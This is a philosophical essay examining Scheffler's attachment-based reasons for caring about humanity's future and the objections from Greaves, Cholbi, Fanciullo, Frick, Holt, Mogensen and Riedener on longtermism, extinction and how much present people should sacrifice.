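Greaves thinks the most charitable reading is that some of Scheffler's reasons are moral. If so, she says, they are "of a piece with" those in the standard account. On this view, future generations matter, and because we are fairly decent and recognise this, we come to love humanity and take satisfaction in work that protects it. Our attachments are then responses to the facts that utilitarians describe.

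This is the weakest part of her reply, because a reason can be moral without being utilitarian. If I promise to help you move house, I have a moral reason to help you rather than someone else who would benefit slightly more. Reasons of reciprocity seem similar, since they come from a relationship between generations.

A utilitarian could instead try to explain attachments by pointing out that the world goes better when people have them. Parents who love their children usually look after them well, and people who love humanity may be more careful with its future. This explains why it is good that people have attachments, but those attachments may still give them reasons to do something other than what utilitarianism recommends. The choral singer has a reason to resist replacement by happier successors who have no use for music, even if total utilitarianism favours the replacement. Greaves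 is right that the two accounts recommend much the same thing when the alternative to human survival is an empty planet, but it doesn't follow that one is the basis of the other.

### What horror at extinction is evidence for

Scheffler also uses our reactions to extinction as evidence about what we value. He thinks they suggest that we care about more than experiences and more than consequences, that we want to preserve what we value, and that we want a personal connection with the future. In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* (2015), Michael Cholbi argues that someone with none of these attitudes would have at least as much reason to hope for a collective afterlife.

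Cholbi says that someone who thinks only experiences have value could still be horrified by extinction, because they sympathise with the last generation, who may grieve, see their projects fail and lose the good experiences that a longer life would have brought. This explanation works well for an asteroid that kills everyone early, but less well for the infertile world, where people lose no more years to death than we do, and much of their remaining distress comes from the belief that it matters whether anyone comes after them.

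Cholbi accepts that people's first reaction to extinction probably isn't a calculation, but he doesn't think that settles the matter. He imagines that environmental damage is making the population fall quickly. We could make sure there are future generations, but their lives would be barely worth living. He thinks no reasonable person would ignore their welfare when deciding whether to create them. That seems right, but Scheffler can agree, since he wants future people to flourish and not merely to exist. He can give some weight to consequences without being a consequentialist.

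Cholbi also doubts that valuing something always involves wanting to preserve it, because people can value childhood without wanting to remain children. In the Oxford lectures, though, Scheffler says only that valuing gives us reasons to preserve things "in most cases". And a consequentialist can want to preserve music simply because more music makes the world better.

On Cholbi's reading, the personal connection matters because Scheffler assumes that people see their lives as stories, which death would leave unfinished if nobody carried on their values. Cholbi finds this hope "strangely egoistic", much as Greaves finds the prudential reading grotesque. The philosopher Galen Strawson describes "episodic" people, who have little sense that their present self existed in the past or will exist in the future. Such people have no life story to complete, but Cholbi points out that they could still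 want humanity to survive because the world would be better for it.

Cholbi acknowledges that Scheffler may never have meant the connection to be tight. Scheffler writes that our reactions "suggest" or "support" these conclusions, and Cholbi thinks he retreats further in his reply to Seana Shiffrin, one of the commentators in *Death and the Afterlife*. Cholbi's argument largely succeeds as an attack on the evidence, because dismay at extinction doesn't show that a person is not a consequentialist. But showing that consequentialists can reach the same conclusion by their own reasoning doesn't refute Scheffler's. Cholbi also concedes that the consequentialist's hope depends on a longer future being better, which it might not be.

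### Fanciullo on value beyond welfare

In his 2018 book, Scheffler also mentions reasons that come from the value of humanity itself and so don't depend on attachment. James Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, groups this idea with other "additional value views", including Johann Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake. On these views, human survival has value beyond the welfare of the people who would live. Fanciullo prefers the "welfare aggregation view", which counts only that welfare.

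Fanciullo compares extinction with a series of possible futures. In one, every life is barely worth living, and he presumes that everyone would prefer this to extinction. In another, every life is barely *not* worth living, and he expects that most people would prefer extinction. We can get from the first future to the second by changing one life at a time, so at some point survival must stop being better than extinction.

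Suppose that 1,000 people would live if humanity survived, and that each life is worth either +1 or −1. With 500 of each, total welfare is zero. Changing one more good life to a bad one leaves 499 good lives and 501 bad ones, a total of −2. If this future is not better than extinction, the additional value of humanity's survival can be no more than 2, which is negligible. If the additional value is 100, survival remains better until there are 450 good lives and 550 bad ones. Fanciullo thinks it would be arbitrary to choose 100, or any other figure, such as 50 or 300.

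One possible reply is that values this different can't be compared precisely, so a future with slightly more bad lives than good ones may be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly equal to it. Fanciullo says the problem would still arise, just at a different point, because at some point survival must become worse than extinction.

He doesn't claim to have refuted additional value views, and accepts that there might be a correct weight that nobody knows. That concession weakens the argument considerably, since the same difficulty arises whenever two things matter. Most of us think it is wrong to break a promise for a trivial benefit and right to break it to save a life, but cannot say exactly where the line falls. The welfare aggregation view avoids this difficulty only by recognising a single kind of value.

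The argument also does not address most of Scheffler's case, as Fanciullo acknowledges when he sets attachment-based reasons aside. Those reasons concern what particular people have reason to do, and need not add anything to the value of an outcome. But we still have to weigh them against the welfare of future people. If all future lives would be miserable, a love of choral music would be a poor reason to want those lives to exist.

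Fanciullo's examples illustrate another difference. A total utilitarian thinks a future in which every life is barely worth living would be better than extinction, and enormously better if there were enough lives. Scheffler wants future people to flourish, and in such a future they might not, so his reasons could support bringing it about much less strongly.

### Scheffler and the longtermist movement

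Writers on longtermism often discuss Scheffler, but he published his two books on future generations in 2013 and 2018, before Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* brought the movement to a wide audience. When Greaves reviewed Scheffler's second book, her paper with MacAskill on the case for longtermism was still unpublished.

The 2018 bibliography suggests that Scheffler was mainly addressing academic philosophers. It lists three works by Parfit, a survey of population axiology by Greaves and two papers by the population ethicist Gustaf Arrhenius. The only work it lists by Nick Bostrom or Toby Ord is their 2006 paper on status quo bias, which bears on the conservative disposition Scheffler describes. It includes none of Bostrom's papers on existential risk and nothing by MacAskill.

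Scheffler has since returned to several of the same themes in *One Life to Lead* (2025), where he argues that leading a recognisably human life requires attachments to particular people and projects. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, says that this rules out impartial maximising of the overall good. Nagel also reports that Scheffler discusses love of humanity and our relation to past and future generations.

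Much of the book argues against Parfit's temporal neutrality, the view that an event's timing makes no difference to how much it matters. Most people would rather have had two hours of pain yesterday than face one hour tomorrow. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, because two hours of pain are worse than one. Scheffler thinks it is reasonable to treat the past and the future differently, since we can still prevent or prepare for future pain.

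Longtermists rely on a different kind of neutrality, between people who live at different times. The economist Tyler Cowen separates the two in *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler's stance on time neutrality* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). He finds some of Scheffler's examples compelling, such as an author who cares how many books she still has ahead of her, but thinks we should still be neutral about time when judging what is best for society. Someone could therefore accept Scheffler's view of how we lead our own lives and still count the welfare of distant generations equally.

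In the Oxford lectures, Scheffler drew a parallel between temporal neutrality and impartial beneficence and refused to treat either as the default. This puts him at odds with a common argument for longtermism, but there are other ways to argue for it, and he also wants humanity to continue indefinitely. Neither Nagel nor Cowen mentions longtermism in his review, and Scheffler seems to have made no published statement about longtermism or effective altruism.

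## How long a future and how much sacrifice the argument supports

Scheffler and the total utilitarian agree that it would be terrible if humanity died out this century. They agree much less about extinction in the distant future, because Scheffler starts from what people value today, and much of that will have disappeared by then.

### Extinction thousands of years from now

Johann Frick argues in his 2017 paper *On the Survival of Humanity* that people's interest in humanity outliving them can't justify guarding against extinction thousands of years away. That interest comes from their projects and traditions, and fades as those projects end and traditions die out. A cancer researcher's work depends on there being patients in a hundred years, but it is hard to see why it would depend on there being any in ten thousand.

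Frick wrote before Scheffler's 2018 book set out its reasons of love and valuation, but Scheffler's 2012 lectures already contain a partial answer. He says it matters to us that human beings survive "even though we know that their values and cultures will change", sometimes in ways we wouldn't welcome. If so, people care about humanity as well as their own traditions, and that concern needn't fade when the traditions do. But this answer bases the argument on love of humanity instead of on what our own activities need to be worthwhile.

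Mark Johnston worries that Scheffler's argument would make the value of our activities depend on humanity lasting for ever. John Danaher explains the worry in a 2014 post for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. If each generation's lives can be valuable only if the next generation's are, then humanity's eventual end would deprive every generation's lives of value, including ours. Life would be like a Ponzi scheme, which collapses when new investors stop paying in. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen replies that a cure for cancer would be well worth finding even if it helped only ten generations. On his view, the value of one generation's activities depends only partly on the next generation, so extinction has less effect on the value of earlier generations' activities.

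The effect of extinction on the value of earlier generations' activities could weaken quickly with distance. Suppose, for illustration, that half the value of each generation's activities is secure and the other half depends on how valuable the next generation's activities are. The last generation then has 50% of the full value, the one before it 75%, and the one before that 87.5%. Ten generations before the end, people have more than 99.9%. This answers Johnston but supports Frick, because people who already have 99.9% of the value gain almost nothing from another thousand generations.

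Frick's remedy is the claim that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Mogensen reports that Frick bases this value on humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. Anyone who recognises this value should care whether humanity survives in the distant future, just as they should care whether it survives the next century. Frick contrasts his view with what he calls the Argument from Additional Lives, on which we should ensure humanity's survival because we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. His own view is compatible with the procreation asymmetry.

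Mogensen thinks Frick's view gives less support to human survival than it seems to. People who accept the asymmetry often say that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. But adding people can then keep other improvements from making the world better overall, so a future with billions more people may be neither better nor worse than extinction, even if humanity's survival is valuable in itself. Mogensen also asks whether humanity deserves to be conserved. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, humanity's end would no longer be "a special tragedy". And humans are wiping out other species at rates comparable to past mass extinctions, which anyone who wants to conserve existing things of value should regret. Doubts about humanity's worth have less force against Scheffler's appeal to love of humanity, since people often go on loving relatives who have behaved terribly.

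### Holt's calculation

Frick sees it as a defect that our interest in the future fades with time, while Jim Holt sees this as a merit. In his 2021 review of *The Precipice* for The New York Review of Books, Holt asks how much people should sacrifice for humanity's future, and argues that Ord's way of valuing that future leads to an absurd answer.

Holt lets V stand for the value of a century of civilisation. He assumes that every century is worth the same, that the risk of extinction in each century is constant, and that value counts equally however far away it is. If the risk per century is r, the expected number of centuries, including the present one, is

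1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r.

With Ord's risk of one in six, humanity's future is worth 6V. Permanently halving the risk to one in twelve would raise that to 12V. If people gave up every dangerous technology and spent their time foraging, writing poems and proving theorems, only natural risks of about one in 10,000 per century would remain, and the future would be worth 10,000V.

Each reduction in risk makes the expected future longer, which makes the next reduction more valuable. Holt concludes that there is "no stable equilibrium point short of bankruptcy". By this reasoning, we should devote all our time and energy to protecting the future. Holt thinks a theory with unlimited demands has probably gone wrong somewhere.

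Holt's figures don't show that the demands are unlimited. The future doubles in value only if the risk stays at one in twelve permanently. If people halve the risk for this century and it then returns to one in six, the future's value rises only from 6V to V + (11/12 × 6V) = 6.5V. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only V.

It also matters how much people must sacrifice for safety. Suppose that reducing the risk from one in 10,000 to one in 15,000 would halve the value of every century. The future would then be worth 7,500V instead of 10,000V, so a total utilitarian would refuse. Holt's objection is much stronger if one generation can secure permanent safety for all the others. If people today could halve the risk forever by giving up everything that makes this century worthwhile, they would lose V and later generations would gain 6V, so a total utilitarian would say they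 should do it.

Among other replies, Ord could say that he doesn't expect the risk to stay constant. Mogensen quotes his view that humanity faces "an unsustainable level of risk", which is unlikely to last more than a few centuries. This reply limits how long people would have to make unusual sacrifices, but it also makes reducing the risk now more valuable. If the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in each later century, halving this century's risk adds about 833V.

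Ord could also point out that his actual proposals are cheap. Holt reports that the world spends less than a hundredth as much on preventing technological self-destruction as on ice cream, and that Ord suggests raising spending on prevention to the same level.

Ord says that humanity needs technology to flourish. In Holt's terms, a century of foraging would be worth less than V, the value of a century like ours. But 10,000 centuries of foraging would be worth at least as much as six of ours unless each were worth less than 0.06% of V. To argue against giving up technology, Ord therefore needs to say that it will make later centuries much better than this one, or much safer.

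Finally, Ord could agree that the future is enormously valuable and deny that people must protect it whatever the sacrifice. A theory of value ranks outcomes, but it doesn't settle how much people can be morally required to give up. Holt acknowledges that Ord never explicitly says how much we should be willing to sacrifice, and some of Ord's five foundations don't require adding up the value of future centuries.

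### Enough future for present projects

Holt bases his own view of how much to sacrifice on Scheffler's idea that people's projects depend on humanity's future. He says we should sacrifice enough to give the values we hold now "a hope of realization", and that protecting humanity beyond that is a job for later generations.

Scheffler doesn't draw this conclusion. Holt calls the motive partly self-interested, but Greaves notes that Scheffler rejects that reading. Holt's limit is also hard to reconcile with Scheffler's wish for the chain of generations to continue indefinitely.

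Holt takes his limit from a passage in Scheffler's lectures that discusses Alvy Singer, Woody Allen's character in *Annie Hall*. As a boy, Alvy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. His doctor tells him that this won't happen for billions of years. Scheffler agrees that most people aren't troubled by such a remote end. They need humanity to survive "for a healthy and indefinitely long period", but not for ever.

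Scheffler isn't sure people have a reason for being calm about extinction in the remote future. He suspects they don't know how to think about billions of years. Holt turns this calm into the principle that our reciprocal relations with future generations eventually end. But if Scheffler's suspicion is right, the calm is poor evidence that remote extinction doesn't matter.

Leaving later dangers to later generations is usually sensible, because if every generation protects the next five hundred years, every century will be protected. But some dangers can only be prevented by people alive now. Suppose engineers could, with little sacrifice, disable a device that would otherwise kill everyone in five thousand years, and nobody will be able to disable it later. Holt's rule gives them almost no reason to do so, while Frick's view gives them a clear one. Scheffler's love of humanity should also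 give them a reason, though he doesn't say how strong it would be at that distance.

Such cases are probably rare. The dangers that worry Ord most could arrive within a hundred years, and everyone in this debate has reason to prevent them. These writers would still disagree about how much to sacrifice, because for a total utilitarian most of the value of surviving this century comes long after Holt would hand over responsibility.

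### Larger, unhappier and stranger futures

The views also differ about what kind of future is worth protecting. The table compares three possible futures. The utilitarian verdicts follow from the definition of total utilitarianism.

| Future | Total utilitarianism | Frick's view | Scheffler's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many equally happy people, for the same length of time | Twice as good | No better as regards survival (follows from Mogensen's account) | No better as regards attachments (inference) |
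| A long history with more misery than happiness | Worse than extinction | Probably not worth preserving (Mogensen's argument) | Not worth preserving (inference) |
| Happy non-human successors who don't share our values | As good as equally happy humans | May not count as survival (inference from Mogensen) | Perhaps "some consolation" (Scheffler), but less without shared values (inference) |

The difference over population is clearest when the total number of people stays the same. Suppose humanity could have either ten billion people in each of 2,000 centuries or twenty billion in each of 1,000. Both histories contain 20 trillion lives, so a total utilitarian has no preference between them if the lives are equally happy. Frick and Scheffler both have reason to prefer the longer history. Mogensen thinks Frick's approach explains why most people want humanity to go on and on, but don't want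 the largest population the Earth can support. Attachments might still give people reason to prefer a larger population in some cases, because a language or a musical tradition needs enough people to keep it alive.

Writers disagree less about the miserable future. Mogensen considers whether someone with Cohen's bias towards existing value could defend human survival even when total utilitarianism favours extinction. He thinks probably not, because Cohen wanted to conserve things that are valuable on the whole, and a humanity that caused so much suffering probably would not be. Scheffler wants future generations to flourish, so he has no reason to want this future either.

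But nobody knows in advance which future they are protecting. Mogensen points out that if humans die out and other animals survive, there is a limit to how bad things can get, because the brightening sun will boil away the seas in one or two billion years. If humans survive, they could spread suffering much further. A total utilitarian can weigh these possibilities by their expected value. A 60% chance of a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100 give survival an expected value of +20, and swapping the probabilities makes it −20. Scheffler has no comparable method for weighing the hope that people will flourish against the risk that they will be miserable.

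In discussing non-human successors, Mogensen contrasts the wish to conserve beings like us with a concern for the values that govern the future. On the second view, our descendants' bodies and minds could become completely alien, provided they changed for the right reasons. Computer emulations of human brains could then count as humanity's continuation even after their values had moved far from ours, if each change could be justified.

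Scheffler discusses a similar case in a footnote to his lectures. In it, a new species of non-human persons appears just as humans die out. If shared values were all that mattered, non-human successors who had them might do just as well as human ones, and human successors without them would be no help. Scheffler thinks that most people hope their successors will share their values, but that the survival of human beings also matters to them separately. The new species might be some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours.

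The same presumably goes for emulated minds. Danaher is less strict than Scheffler about species and thinks human-like beings with similar goals would be enough.

### Caring less about people in the far future

Even our biological descendants may become very unlike us. Riedener argues in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that this gives us reasons to care less about people in the far future than about strangers alive today.

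He doesn't think distance in time matters in itself. If the universe froze at midnight and restarted a thousand years later without anyone noticing, you would have no less reason today to buy your partner a birthday present. Special relationships don't solve the problem either. They let you favour your friends over strangers, but helping a quadrillion strangers would still be more important than almost anything else.

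Riedener's first reason is that it is inauthentic to act for the sake of something whose value you can't appreciate. His example is Leah, who teaches Zen although she finds meditation tedious and doesn't understand the philosophy. People in a million years might enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around an audience that can sense magnetic fields. We couldn't appreciate it, and we can't even imagine most of what will make those people's lives good.

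His second reason concerns meaning. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila uses it to have a daughter, Imani, whom she brings up with great care. Imani's happy life adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because it reflects Djamila's character and values. This would be true even if Egan could have predicted that Imani's life would go so well. Someone who helps make a good life possible in a million years by funding AI safety research is more like Egan than Djamila.

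These arguments assume that lives in the far future will be radically different from ours, and that welfare consists partly of goods such as friendship and achievement. If only pleasure and pain mattered, we could appreciate what was good or bad for people whenever they lived. Even on Riedener's assumptions, his argument seems weaker for suffering than for happiness, because we know why agony is bad even though we have no idea what schmusic is like.

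A longtermist could reply that there are so many future people that their interests could still dominate, even if each counted for a hundred thousand times less than someone alive today. Riedener answers that his reasons don't work like a fixed discount. He argues that someone who always put the far future first, and used the needs of living people only to break ties, would have a life almost without authenticity or meaning. He thinks that at some point living people should come first however many future people are at stake, but admits it is difficult to say where that point is.

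Most people are far from this limit on sacrifice, so Riedener still thinks we should spend much more on the long-term future than we do. He thinks the United States, for example, should invest more in AI safety but also help Ukraine for the Ukrainians' own sake, even if that isn't best in the very long term. Riedener's way of limiting sacrifice is better than Holt's, because it doesn't require us to value the future only as far as our own projects need it.

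Riedener accepts that people might care authentically about the flourishing of humanity as a species, and cites Frick and Ord for the idea. But he doubts that this concern could outweigh all nearer ones, since the far future seemed so important only because it could contain so many people. The same doubt applies to Scheffler's reasons, because they don't depend on how many people will live. They could justify spending far more on preventing extinction than the world spends now, but they are unlikely to justify putting it ahead of everything else.
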